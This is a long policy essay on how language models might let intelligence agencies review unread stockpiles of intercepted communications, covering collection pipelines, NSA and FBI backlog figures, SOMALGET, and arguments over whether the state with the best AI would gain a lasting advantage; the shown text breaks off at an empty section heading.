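# Using AI to Read Stockpiled Signals Intelligence and Unanalyzed Intercepts

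## What intelligence agencies store and why most of it goes unread

Signals intelligence, or SIGINT, is intelligence that governments draw from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, such as radar emissions. The best-known SIGINT agencies are the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and GCHQ in Britain. Both intercept far more calls, messages and files than their staff could examine, and keep part of what they intercept. AI models can now transcribe, translate and read this stored material, so agencies might learn more by going back through it, including recordings from years ago.

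Agencies classify most facts about this work, so outsiders rely mainly on official statements, a few audits and the documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. Most published figures are therefore more than ten years old, and the public has no reliable figure for how much agencies store today.

### Basic terms

An intercept is one captured communication. Its content is what the people said or wrote, and its metadata is the record of who contacted whom, when and where. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), an American study of whether software could replace mass collection, includes an invented record of a three-minute call, late in the evening, to a number that the directory lists as a pizza shop. The metadata is enough to guess what the call was about. Metadata is also compact and easy for computers to search, while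 content takes up more room and a person or a machine has to understand it.

A selector is an identifier, such as a phone number or an email address, that an agency uses to pick out communications. In targeted collection, the agency stores only what its selectors or other narrow filters pick out, while in bulk collection it stores whole streams. The National Research Council calls collection bulk when a significant part of the retained data concerns identifiers that were not targets at the time, whatever the size of the database. For example, saving the email of one address found on an arrested terrorist's phone is targeted collection, while saving the email of everyone who uses a large provider is bulk.

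American law treats targeted and bulk collection differently. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires the NSA to start from a specific foreign target, and the agency had nearly 350,000 of them in 2025, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026). Executive Order 12333, which covers collection abroad, lets agencies collect in bulk.

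### One call, from the cable to the report

Suppose a man in France phones his brother in Yemen and they speak Arabic. Neither is a known target. Several things have to go right before an agency learns anything from the call.

To collect a call, an agency first needs access to the link that carries it. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), the group of British parliamentarians that oversees the agencies, reported that GCHQ's bulk systems work on a very small percentage of the links that make up the internet. GCHQ never gets a call that travels over any other link. Even when the link is tapped, machines still have to decode several layers of transmission protocol to recover the audio from a channel full of unrelated traffic.

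Software then selects what to retain using a rule that the National Research Council calls a discriminant. One of its examples, "all telephone calls from France to Yemen", would keep the brothers' call, but a list of particular phone numbers would miss it because neither man is on anyone's list. The rule has to be simple enough for machines to apply as the data streams past, and they discard whatever doesn't match within minutes or hours.

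A call that passes the filter goes into a database, but it may be deleted before anyone listens to it. Agencies delete some material because the law limits how long they can keep it. They have also lost material they should have kept because they lacked storage space. *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005), an audit by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, described FBI recording systems that automatically deleted old audio to make room for new. In three of the eight offices the auditors tested, the deleted material may have included recordings related to Al Qaeda that no linguist had reviewed.

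The next step is transcription, which for most of the history of telephone interception meant a person listening with headphones. "There weren't enough ears," Thomas Drake, a former NSA voice-processing specialist, told The Intercept (2015), a news site that drew on the Snowden archive. In 2004 the NSA responded with RHINEHART, software that let analysts search recorded speech for words such as "detonator" in incoming calls and months of past traffic. Its successor, VoiceRT, was designed to index a million "cuts", or pieces of audio, per day. The transcripts were rough. Dan Kaufman, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told the site in 2015 that transcribing telephone conversation was "super hard", because the line is noisy and people talk informally. The brothers' call is missed at this stage if the software mishears it or copes badly with their dialect, or if they never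 say a word that an analyst thought to search for.

If a search does turn up the call, someone has to understand it. The NSA does not publish figures on its linguists' workload, but auditors have measured the workload at the FBI, which wiretaps suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States. The FBI had 1,214 linguists in April 2004. They had to do much more than translate, because the speakers often suspected that someone was listening and used coded words. Hiring more linguists was slow, and the FBI estimated that vetting eliminated over 90 percent of the applicants for contract work. Fine (2010) told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that the process had lengthened to about 19 months and that in 2008 the bureau met its hiring targets in only 2 of 14 critical languages.

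An analyst then has to choose to open the item. At GCHQ, according to an opening statement by the Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), analysts get search results as a list and rank the entries to decide which to read. They open only a tiny percentage, even of communications they know concern a national security target, because they lack the capacity to read them all. They are much less likely to open the communications of two brothers whom nobody suspects.

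The last step is a report to policy makers or other analysts. A report contains only what its author judged relevant to a question someone was asking at the time, so an hour of conversation may become one sentence or be left out entirely. Under American rules, reports also normally mask the names of Americans.

### How much goes unread

The most quoted figures come from the NSA's *The National Security Agency* (2013), a statement issued two months after the first stories from Snowden's documents. It said that the internet carried 1,826 petabytes of information per day and that the NSA "touches" about 1.6 percent of it. The agency said it selects 0.025 percent of that portion for review, and concluded that its analysts look at 0.00004 percent of the world's traffic. The NSA and Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Joint Statement* later repeated that last number as fact.

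The NSA multiplied incorrectly, since 0.025 percent of 1.6 percent is 0.0004 percent, ten times the published figure. In volume, the agency touched about 29 petabytes a day and selected about 7.3 terabytes. Techdirt's *Did The NSA Think The Public Can't Do Math?* quotes the whole passage, including the agency's claim of "less than one part in a million"; the correct product is four parts in a million. The same error affects the NSA's comparison with a dime on a basketball court, which should have been about seven dimes. One of the two inputs may have been wrong and the final figure right, but outsiders cannot tell.

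Even the corrected share is a poor guide to how many conversations people examined, because it measures bytes, and an hour of video takes up as much room as hundreds of thousands of short messages. The agency also did not define "touches". At standard digital telephone quality, 7.3 terabytes would hold roughly 250,000 hours of speech, enough to keep more than 30,000 people listening for eight hours every day. If much of the selected data was speech or text, people must have left a great deal of what was "selected for review" unopened.

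Britain's equivalent figure is secret. The Intelligence and Security Committee reported that GCHQ considers thousands of items a day to be the most valuable, but Just Security noted that the published report blacks out how many thousands.

The FBI's numbers are smaller and much firmer, and they concern targeted wiretaps, where one would expect the least waste. In the last quarter of 2003 its linguists had the capacity to review only 76 percent of its ongoing counterterrorism and counterintelligence intercepts. A later audit covered several years of collection up to 2008. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, drew these totals from it:

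| Material | Collected | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-language text pages | 4.8 million | none |
| Audio | 4.8 million hours | 1.2 million hours |
| Electronic files | 46 million | 14.2 million |

The FBI's staff kept up with the pages of text but left a quarter of the audio unheard and almost a third of the electronic files unopened. About 1.1 million hours of the unheard audio came from counterintelligence, the pursuit of foreign spies.

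How much of this matters is less clear. For counterterrorism audio, the raw data showed a backlog of nearly 47,000 hours. The FBI put it at 4,770 after removing duplicates, English-only recordings, and audio from inactive cases or expired court orders. Fine thought the true figure was somewhere in between. These counts differ tenfold for one category at one agency, so larger estimates deserve caution, because a store of unheard recordings includes copies, noise and modem tones as well as conversations.

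Much of the rest went unheard by design. The Department of Justice (2010) told Congress that the FBI aimed to review all of its counterterrorism audio but could not do the same for counterintelligence, which made up more than 80 percent of the audio from its intelligence wiretaps. Linguists took the most promising material first, and the department expected that some of the remainder would never be heard. The unheard quarter is therefore the audio that looked least useful given what people knew at the time, rather than a random sample.

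### SOMALGET, a system for looking back

Some collection systems exist because analysts do not know in advance what will matter. The best documented is SOMALGET, which the NSA used to record virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and keep the audio for about 30 days. The main source is a leaked NSA memo (2014), which an archive of Snowden's documents lists as *Somalget* and dates to May 2012.

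An ordinary wiretap starts recording only after an agency has chosen a selector, so it misses anything the person said earlier. SOMALGET instead sent analysts the metadata of all calls immediately and held the audio in a buffer, from which they could fetch any call later. The NSA called this "retrospective retrieval". The analysts were looking for drug traffickers and people smugglers, who tended to use prepaid calling cards to avoid detection, so they watched the number ranges of newly activated accounts. When the pattern of calls from one number looked suspicious, they could listen to conversations from before anyone had noticed it and immediately check their suspicion. The system's database managed roughly 5 billion call events.

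The memo credited the method with "real breakthroughs" and supported extending it beyond the two countries where it then ran. The memo promoted its writers' own system to colleagues and gave no count of cases or arrests. American officials did not confirm the program. When the Bahamian government asked for an explanation, the US embassy in Nassau said it would not comment on "every specific alleged intelligence activity", as The Intercept (2014) reported.

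Human listening was again the bottleneck. *NSA has system capable of recording an entire country's phone calls* (Scuiletti, 2014) relayed the Washington Post's finding that analysts using MYSTIC, the wider program to which SOMALGET belonged, heard "a fraction of 1 percent" of the calls. New calls overwrote old ones after about 30 days, though the period could vary with disk space, power and the level of traffic. Analysts sent millions of voice clips onward for processing each month, and some of those may survive. The other calls are presumably gone, so AI could not transcribe them now.

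### The backlog and the stockpile

The stockpile is everything that an agency has collected and still stores, and the backlog is the part that no analyst has examined. For example, a recording that a linguist listened to in 2009 and filed away is still in the stockpile but no longer in the backlog.

The distinction matters because examined material can yield more on a second reading. An analyst who listened to a minister's calls to learn about a trade negotiation had no reason to write down the name of an engineer the minister mentioned in passing. If that engineer turns up in a weapons program ten years later, analysts can use the old recording to answer a question that nobody had thought to ask. In a similar case from the National Research Council, a country without nuclear weapons suddenly tests one. Earlier intercepts of its leaders, collected for other purposes, may reveal what they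 intended, but the network of companies that supplied the parts will probably appear only in bulk data, because no one was targeting those companies.

Agencies plan for retrospective exploitation, which means drawing intelligence from stored material long after collecting it. The Department of Justice told Congress that the FBI archives its unreviewed recordings so that linguists can return to them "as additional intelligence warrants". The practice is limited by what the agency collected because, as the National Research Council noted, smarter searching cannot find information that isn't there.

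### What language models change

The same committee thought in 2015 that automatic analysis was unlikely to replace human analysts, though it might assist them. The tools it considered mostly matched identifiers, counted connections or spotted keywords. A large language model, by contrast, is a program that can translate, summarize and answer questions about text, abilities it acquired by learning to predict what comes next in an enormous body of writing. It processes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and the number of tokens largely determines what a job costs. The most capable general-purpose models at any time are called frontier models. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Intelligence agencies and their rivals can therefore run them on their own closed networks.

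Language models matter for intercepts mainly because they can search by meaning. RHINEHART could find a call in which someone said "detonator". Just Security points out that a language model can interpret colloquial or allusive language, and if an analyst asks who is organizing a protest, it can pick out a person whose messages never contain the word. It can also combine information from thousands of documents at once. The same article warns that models produce confident falsehoods and that their answers are hard to trace to a source, which is a serious defect when analysts must document where each claim came from. Interest in such tools predates the current models. *The Collection Edge*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS published early in the Covid-19 pandemic, called sorting collected data the most immediate use of AI in processing intelligence, because the volumes far exceeded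 what analysts could handle.

If models can cheaply review the intercepts that linguists and analysts could not, which make up most of the store, agencies might finally learn what was said in the brothers' call and millions like it. People disagree about how much that would be worth. It depends partly on whether any value is left, since analysts have already taken what looked best and much of the remainder is old, trivial or noise. It also depends on whether AI can extract that value from bad audio in many languages without producing more false leads than analysts can check, and on whether the advantage would last or rival states would soon be reading their own stockpiles with models almost as good.

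## The argument that the state with the best AI gains most from its stockpile

Anne Neuberger worked at the NSA before becoming deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology in the Biden White House. In *Spy vs. AI*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2025, she argued that the United States should aim to be "first to benefit from AI" in intelligence. Her model was the U-2 spy plane. In the early 1950s the United States still relied on German reconnaissance photographs from the Second World War, which were too old to show what the Soviet military could do. Within a few years the U-2 was supplying new pictures, including some of Soviet missile sites in Cuba.

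Neuberger's comparison favors new collection over old files. Other writers think that AI will also open up the past, and their claims can support a stronger argument about stockpiles. No one seems to have published that argument as a whole. Its parts come from former officials, think tanks in Washington and Canberra, and a well-known writer on computer security. Put together, they run as follows:

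1. The scarce input in signals intelligence is the time of people who can listen, read and judge.
2. AI makes that work cheap.
3. Agencies already hold large stockpiles, so they can gain without any new collection.
4. People whom agencies recorded years ago could not guard against a reader that did not yet exist.
5. A rival that catches up later cannot undo what the leader has already learned.

If all five claims hold, the state that gets the best models first also gains a lasting benefit from its stockpile. The first four claims are empirical. The last is partly true by definition, since a rival's new software does not erase the leader's files, but whether the knowledge stays useful is also an empirical question.

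### Why cheap reading matters most for old material

Almost everyone who writes on the subject accepts that agencies are short of people rather than data. In CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, Emily Harding, the think tank's intelligence program director, recalls that information from behind the Iron Curtain was once rare enough to risk lives for. Now, she writes, "Information is cheap. Processing it is expensive". Neuberger said that analysts had gone from too little information to too much within a generation, according to *Artificial intelligence and the future of espionage* (2025) in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). In Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026), NSA official David Imbordino complained that "Volume has always been a problem". Buyouts and early retirements have also left the United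 States with fewer experienced analysts, according to Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis*.

A shortage of reading time does not explain every intelligence failure, though. Harding recounts that Israel had a copy of Hamas's attack plan at least a year before October 7, 2023, and that an analyst warned months ahead that a Hamas exercise matched the plan. She blames the failure on fixed assumptions, which faster reading would not have changed.

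The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, has argued that AI can relieve the shortage. Its *Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2023) predicted that language models would let agencies cover more subjects in greater depth. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint report with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes one way this could happen. Analysts usually support an argument with a few strong pieces of evidence gathered by hand, so they may miss one that contradicts it, while a model can take in far more material at once. SCSP and ASPI also expected future systems to do routine translation on their own, and urged agencies to hurry because adversaries would adopt the same tools. They drew these conclusions from workshops, expert interviews and published literature, not from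 trials on intercepts.

Cheaper reading makes more difference to old material than to new. An agency with few linguists will assign them to this morning's calls before those from 2009, so the old recordings never get heard. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 hours of old audio contain one thing worth $100,000 to the agency. If a linguist costs $50 an hour, listening to everything costs $500,000, and the agency is right to leave the recordings alone. If software can screen an hour for ten cents, the same job costs $1,000 and becomes worth doing.

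Linguists must still check whatever the software flags. If each false alarm takes an hour to check, 100 of them add $5,000 and the search is still well worth doing, but 10,000 add $500,000 and eliminate the saving. Whether AI makes reading cheap therefore depends on how often the models are wrong as well as on what they cost to run.

### Stockpiles that already exist

A state could gain from material it has already stored without tapping another cable or planting another bug. Rivals would also find the work hard to notice, since it would all happen on its intelligence agency's own computers. Just Security points out that American programs have accumulated vast amounts of Americans' information, including the content of their communications, and that language models would expand what the government can do with it. The article warns about privacy, but the same reasoning applies to whatever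 those programs hold on foreigners.

In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) distinguishes surveillance, which records where people went and whom they talked to, from spying, which records what they said. Computers made surveillance easy long ago, and because companies and governments save the data, they can search it "backwards in time". Spying remained labor-intensive because someone had to listen. Schneier expects AI to remove that limit, so that a government could search old recordings to find out who has discussed a topic in the past month and how the discussion changed. If someone did something suspicious, it could check whether anybody had told them to do it.

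Schneier worries about governments and companies listening to whole populations. He does not discuss competition between states or whether it matters who gets the best models first.

A large stockpile helps whichever state owns it, which may not be the state with the best AI. In *Anne Neuberger on AI*, an early 2025 interview in The Record, Neuberger said that China's strength in AI owed much to its data, such as images from the millions of Hikvision cameras installed around the world. She was talking about training facial recognition models, but a state with better recordings could also learn more from them than a rival with a slightly better model could learn from its own. The leader in AI gains most only if it also holds a good stockpile on its rivals. The United States plausibly does, given the reach shown in Snowden's documents, but outsiders cannot compare its holdings with China's.

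### People who could not know what was coming

How carefully people speak depends on who they think is listening and what the listener can do. A man buying parts for a weapons program in 2012 might have thought that one dull call among millions, in a regional dialect and with no suspicious words, was safe enough. He may have been right at the time, but if the recording survives, he cannot change what he said.

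Some precautions can even make a person easier to find later. Schneier gives the example of searching for pairs of phones that moved toward each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later while moving apart. The owners presumably turned them off so that nobody could track or overhear their meeting, but doing so reveals the meeting once a computer can search everyone's movements for that pattern.

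Writers on human spying have taken this idea furthest. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) quotes the columnist David Ignatius on dead drops, hiding places where one spy leaves something for another to collect. A hidden camera may record an officer's route to the site and the agent's visit a week later, so that even spies who "weren't caught red-handed" could be caught afterwards. Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, adds that keeping the data was never enough by itself, because nearly all of it shows innocent activity and until recently security services could not spare the labor to search it.

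SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) describes a similar problem with false names. Intelligence officers used to follow the rule "one country, one alias", but facial recognition can now match an officer to old photographs online and reveal their real name. CSIS's Harding imagines a security service that starts with one picture of a suspected officer meeting a source, then uses AI to trace where that officer has been over the past ten years, and with whom.

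These examples mostly involve cameras, photographs and phone locations, and SCSP expressly left signals intelligence out of its study. Extending them to recorded speech is a reasonable inference, but matching a face is easier than understanding an allusive conversation on a bad line. Trained spies have also long assumed that they might be overheard. The premise is more convincing for the people around them, such as relatives, drivers and suppliers, who had less reason to be careful.

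Mulligan also notes that no system can tell from the act alone whether someone who drops a paper cup in the street is leaving a message for a spy. Many people drop cups every day, and hardly any of them are leaving messages. But a security service can look closely at every cup dropped by someone it already suspects. One new name can therefore give meaning to years of recordings that had looked harmless, which is why Mulligan thinks a leaked list of undercover officers would do far more damage now than in the past.

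### What a leader might find

The most valuable discoveries would concern people and arrangements that last for years. CSIS's *The Analytic Edge*, a brief from about 2020, predicted that AI would help analysts map weapons procurement, sanctions evasion and the inner circles of foreign leaders. Schneier suggests working out an organization's structure by looking for someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then for everyone those people pass the instructions on to. Harding proposes having a model summarize ten years of a leader's speeches in ten minutes to study how that leader makes decisions. Private calls could reveal more than speeches, because they might show what a negotiator was willing to accept before the negotiator conceded it in public.

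| Finding | What a model might look for in old material | What the target could do on learning of the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and undercover officers | Two people whose calls or movements repeatedly coincide, or one voice or face under two names | Withdraw them, if there is time |
| Networks | One person's instructions reappearing in other people's calls | Replace members and change who reports to whom |
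| Procurement channels | Companies, banks and shippers that recur around a weapons program | Close the front companies and open new ones |
| Negotiating habits | Differences between private limits and public demands | Very little, short of replacing the negotiator |

Some of these findings would stay useful longer than others. A front company from 2012 may have closed long ago, in which case its name is useful mainly as a lead to the people who ran it, who may have set up a successor. A young diplomat whom a foreign service recruited in 2012 may be an ambassador by now, so the recording could be worth more today than when the agency made it.

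### One-time and continuing gains

None of these writers claims that the leader would keep what it had learned even if a rival caught up. SCSP comes closest. In 2023 it feared that autocratic states might gain a technological lead that the United States would find extraordinarily hard to match. That concern is about a lasting lead in technology, whereas the stockpile argument could hold even if the lead were short.

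A much better AI reader gives an agency two kinds of gain. Going through its stored intercepts, which economists would call a stock because they have built up over time, yields a one-time gain. New traffic is a flow, since it keeps arriving, and reading it faster or more fully than before yields a continuing gain.

To collect the one-time gain ahead of a rival, the leader only has to read its stockpile and act on what it finds before the rival catches up. A linguist who listened for 2,000 hours a year would need 600 years to hear the FBI's 1.2 million hours of unreviewed audio. If one machine could screen recordings 100 times faster than people speak, 100 machines would finish in five days, and 10,000 machines could get through a store a thousand times larger in about 50 days. People would need much longer, perhaps many months, to check the results and act on them, but a lead of a year or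 two might still be enough.

Reading new traffic gives the leader a continuing advantage over its rival only while its models are better. A six-month lead gives it six months of that advantage. After that, the leader still benefits from reading new traffic, but the rival reads its own just as well. The leader's targets can also adapt by meeting in person or saying less on the phone, whereas the people in the old recordings can't change what they said.

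A short lead could also help the leader protect itself. It would learn what such a search can find by searching its own stockpile first. It could then guess what the rival's recordings might reveal about its own agents and suppliers, and move them before the rival had models good enough to search those recordings. The rival would still eventually have a one-time gain of its own, but some of what it found would be out of date.

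In practice the two gains overlap. This year's traffic becomes part of next year's stockpile, and each better model is a reason to search the stockpile again. The first thorough search would probably find the most, but it would not find everything of value.

Most people with experience inside the agencies emphasize the continuing gain. Jennifer Ewbank, who ran digital innovation at the CIA until early 2024, writes in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that she wants AI to shorten the time between collecting data and using it. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) contrasts traditional intelligence, which often looks back at past events, with a future system that uses real-time data to try to shape what adversaries do next. SCSP also puts speed first in the contest with China, and it expects most of the useful sources to be public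 or commercial. It predicts that AI will spread intelligence capabilities to many more actors, which would make a continuing advantage harder to keep.

Neuberger's view falls somewhere between these positions. She has suggested that AI could spot patterns that precede a missile launch, which depends on current data. But The Strategist reports that she also wants policymakers to be able to question thousands of existing assessments through a chat program. That would get new value from an archive, though one of finished reports rather than raw intercepts.

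Former officials may emphasize speed because they think old intercepts are worth little, or because policymakers usually ask about the present. An agency that was finding foreign agents in its old recordings would also have good reason to keep quiet about it. Historians learned only decades later how much American codebreakers had drawn from old Soviet telegrams in the Venona project.

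## The arguments that the gain would be small or brief

Critics of the stockpile argument can draw on two bodies of research. Research on how technologies spread suggests that a leader's gain would be brief, because rivals would soon have models good enough for the job. The gain would also be small, research on intelligence failures suggests, because governments often make mistakes even after someone has read the crucial message. This research mainly concerns industry, weapons and surprise attacks, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to old recordings.

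### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University's Elliott School, asked why technological revolutions lift some states above others. He used statistics and the history of industrial revolutions to argue that it mattered more how widely a state used the new technology than whether, as is often argued, it made the breakthrough first and dominated the resulting industry.

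Ding was writing about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which almost every industry can use. Such a technology does little for national power while only a few leading firms have it. Ordinary firms have to learn to use it, which can take decades and requires many competent engineers rather than a few brilliant ones. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States, which had a broad supply of mechanical engineers and used machine tools in many industries, overtook Britain as the leading economy.

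Ding thinks the AI race is "less about innovation than implementation", as Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) put it. In his book, he judged the United States better placed than China to train the people AI requires and spread them through the economy. A reviewer in Asia Policy (2025) pointed out that the argument depends on AI turning out to be a general-purpose technology, and that Ding acknowledged how speculative such forecasts are.

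Michael Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, concluded that a state needs both the money to buy or build a new military technology and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and operates to use it. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly quotes his claim that these requirements influence both how fast an innovation spreads and how it affects international politics. His cases include aircraft carriers, which require a lot of money and organizational change, and suicide bombing, which costs little but was adopted slowly by armed groups with settled methods. A state that doesn't adopt an innovation can try to counter it or form an alliance.

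Together, these ideas make a strong case that a lead in models would give only a brief lead in intelligence. A rival does not need the world's best model to tell a call about centrifuge parts from a call about a wedding. Once its model is good enough, its results depend on whether its analysts trust the software, whether its databases connect, and whether anyone has reorganized the work around the new tools, and a state with the best models in the world could be mediocre at all three.

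The best reply to the diffusion argument is that some intercepts need a better model than others. Much weaker models may do as well as the best ones on clear speech about an obvious subject, but the most valuable calls may be those in which cautious people speak in hints over a bad line. If only the best models can follow such calls, a small lead matters more than the argument implies.

### Whether intelligence agencies fit the pattern

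Ding's theory concerns whole economies. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explained that technologies have a significant impact only when they reach their potential users, which for a general-purpose technology means nearly every sector. A stockpile of intercepts has very few potential users. In the United States, almost all the adoption would take place in secret at the NSA and a few other agencies.

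With so few adopters, the process could take a year or two instead of the decades Ding's theory suggests. An agency does not have to wait for thousands of firms to retrain their staff. A few hundred engineers with a large data center might be able to run a model over everything the agency holds. A short lead is enough to get the one-time gain from a stockpile.

But rivals can take the same shortcut. Ding favored the United States partly because he expected it to spread AI skills across its economy. A rival's SIGINT agency doesn't need those skills to be widespread. One well-funded Chinese agency could use AI superbly even if China's hospitals and small manufacturers were years behind America's in using it. The national advantage Ding identified would then matter little.

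Secrecy can also delay an agency's use of a new model until rivals have caught up. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. When Microsoft announced in May 2024 that it was offering the model for top-secret networks, the government had not yet accredited it for classified use, according to Newsday. A rival that took a year to build an equivalent model and a month to approve it could have started reading intercepts with it before American agencies did. Thousands of American analysts were already using Osiris, a CIA system with a chatbot, but it used only unclassified material from public and commercial sources. Approval may be quicker now, but agencies will always have reason to be cautious about software that handles their most sensitive files.

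Classification also makes it harder for colleagues to learn from each other, whereas firms in an open economy can see what their competitors do and copy it. In a 2010 internal document that The Intercept later published, an NSA analyst asked, "Anyone know just how many tools are available at the Agency, alone?" The analyst also wondered how anybody starting a project would find out whether someone else was already working on it.

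In Horowitz's terms, reading a stockpile with AI probably costs a large state little money but requires a lot of organizational change. The advantage would then go to whichever service could change its habits fastest. Outsiders have almost no way of knowing which service that is, and it might be a rival's. This is a serious objection to the idea that the state with the best models must gain most, but a weaker objection to the narrower claim that a leader could learn lasting secrets from its old recordings before a rival caught up.

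### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

The argument that reading was never the main problem usually starts with Pearl Harbor. By 1941 American codebreakers could read Japan's secret diplomatic messages, yet the Japanese attack on the naval base in Hawaii that December surprised the United States. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, separated signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the much larger mass of evidence that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. She argued that American officials were surprised because they could not pick out the signals, although they had plenty of them.

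Signals look clear only afterwards, because at the time each could mean several things. Those about Pearl Harbor were mixed in with many others about the war in Europe, and there had already been alerts in June, July and October of 1941. People also paid most attention to evidence that fitted what they expected, such as a Japanese move southward or into Siberia. The foreword to Wohlstetter's book described the danger as "a poverty of expectations" rather than a lack of skill in reading signals. In a passage that CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes, Wohlstetter noted the progress of machine decoding and machine translation but thought that the balance had still shifted toward the surprise attacker.

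Later research complicated this account, because American analysts had been unable to read some of the most revealing messages before the attack. Frederick Parker, in *A New View of Pearl Harbor*, argued that Navy analysts might have predicted the attack if they could have decrypted and translated certain Japanese naval messages in time. The National Cryptologic Foundation counts 188 such messages and says that together they would have made Japan's intentions clear. This is the strongest evidence against Wohlstetter, but the United States did not break the naval code until early 1942, so faster reading alone would not have helped. The people who saw the pattern in those messages also already knew that the attack had happened.

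The "bomb plot" message is a better test, because the Americans could read its code. It showed an unusual Japanese interest in the exact positions of ships in Pearl Harbor. Tom Johnson, then head of the NSA's history division, writes in *Every Cryptologist Should Know about Pearl Harbor* that the Americans intercepted the message in September but did not decrypt it until October, because they had a heavy workload and gave that code low priority. AI could plausibly have saved those weeks.

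But at least five weeks remained before the attack. Laurance Safford, the Navy's senior codebreaker, drafted a blunt warning for Admiral Kimmel, the fleet commander in Hawaii. Admiral Turner, the chief of naval war plans, had taken control of what intelligence went out, and the Navy never sent the warning. So a quarrel between officers in Washington did more harm than the delay in reading.

Johnson also describes a failure that AI might have prevented. Senior officials had only a few minutes with each secret decrypt and had to remember the earlier ones, with no files to consult. Only one officer in Army intelligence seems to have tried to connect the sources on the Far East. A modern model could have compared every message about Pearl Harbor within minutes, and Johnson believes that rigorous analysis of all the sources would have revealed the danger. The CIA reviewer, L. B. Kirkpatrick, thought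 that reforms after the war had fixed many of these weaknesses. Even with a model, officials who expected an attack on the Philippines would probably have asked about the Philippines. They could also have asked it to report anything odd, but someone would still have had to take the answer seriously.

### Analysts with too much to read

By 2010 the agencies had far more noise to deal with. That February, British officials drafted a secret report, which The Intercept (2016) obtained from the Snowden archive. They wrote that MI5, the domestic security service, could collect "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully" and might miss life-saving intelligence in data it already held. A second report, in March, cited "a lack of staff and tools" as the cause.

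Like the FBI's unheard wiretaps, the British program PRESTON was targeted collection. It intercepted the communications of named suspects under warrants. According to a 2009 study, the program collected more than 5 million calls, messages and other items in six months, and nobody viewed 97 percent of them.

Critics of mass surveillance often cite the MI5 reports as evidence that agencies collect too much. The reports fit the case for AI at least as well, since AI could read what officials lack the staff and tools to read. But they are not neutral evidence, because officials prepared the February draft to brief the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, and an agency that might want money from the Treasury has reason to stress what it cannot do with its current funding.

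Some NSA analysts complained instead that the agency had too much to choose from. "Too Many Choices", a January 2011 column in the NSA's *The SIGINT Philosopher* series, compared the agency to a shopper who can't decide between jam, jelly and fruit spread. It called the condition "analysis paralysis" and urged colleagues to set priorities before collecting more data. A year later, another analyst told a story about two people who buy melons for a dollar each, sell them for a dollar each, and wonder whether they need a bigger truck. The Intercept, which published about a dozen such documents, noted that some of the writers thought the agency was coping well.

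Most of these complaints are about the limits of human attention. Two of the NSA writers quoted the economist Herbert Simon's remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". AI might relieve that shortage, because a model can compare a thousand options without tiring and read all of a suspect's traffic rather than the 3 percent that a person has time for. The overload documents are therefore weaker evidence against AI than they first appear.

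An NSA columnist predicted in "Cognitive Overflow?" that someone would say technology would ease the burden, and answered that more computing power had often increased the demands on people instead. That was a fair description of earlier tools, which mostly helped analysts find more things to read. Language models can also do some of the reading, so the past may be a poor guide.

Whether people's workload falls depends on what the models pass on to them. A GCHQ slideshow compared two lists of leads. An analyst with three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow it up. Three hundred leads, ten of them interesting, are "probably not much use". The longer list contains ten times as many good leads, but the analyst has to check 30 leads for each good one instead of three. A model that produced the longer list would add to the analyst's workload.

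### Faster reading in a slow system

Agencies already use AI for some of this work. According to a 2026 essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, the NSA's language software identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. The essay's main point is that the rest of the system has not kept up. A machine may find a connection in seconds, but the analyst can still wait hours or days while other agencies comment, someone validates the sources and a manager approves the product. Speeding up one stage can make matters worse by overwhelming the next.

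Review capacity could limit the gain from AI. Suppose an agency's analysts find 50 things a day worth reporting and its reviewers can check 200. If AI raises the number of finds to 5,000, the agency can issue only 200 reports a day, so its output rises fourfold rather than a hundredfold and 4,800 finds a day go unreviewed.

Hiring more reviewers would help only up to a point. Alex Young (2013), in *Too Much Information*, argued that larger intelligence organizations are harder to coordinate and more prone to circular reporting, in which one piece of information reaches an analyst by two routes and seems to confirm itself. A model reading old intercepts could easily make the same mistake. If it read a 2012 call and three reports based on that call, it might count four sources instead of one.

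There are two good replies to the essay's argument. The agency in the example can choose the best 200 of its 5,000 finds, and if it ranks them well, those might be worth far more than four times the original 50. Delay also matters less for old material. A three-day wait for approval may be too long to stop a bombing, but it will rarely matter if the evidence is a call from 2012 about someone who is still spying. The Cipher Brief is concerned with helping policymakers and commanders decide quickly, and its objection is strongest for those decisions.

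### Leaders who hear the warning and dismiss it

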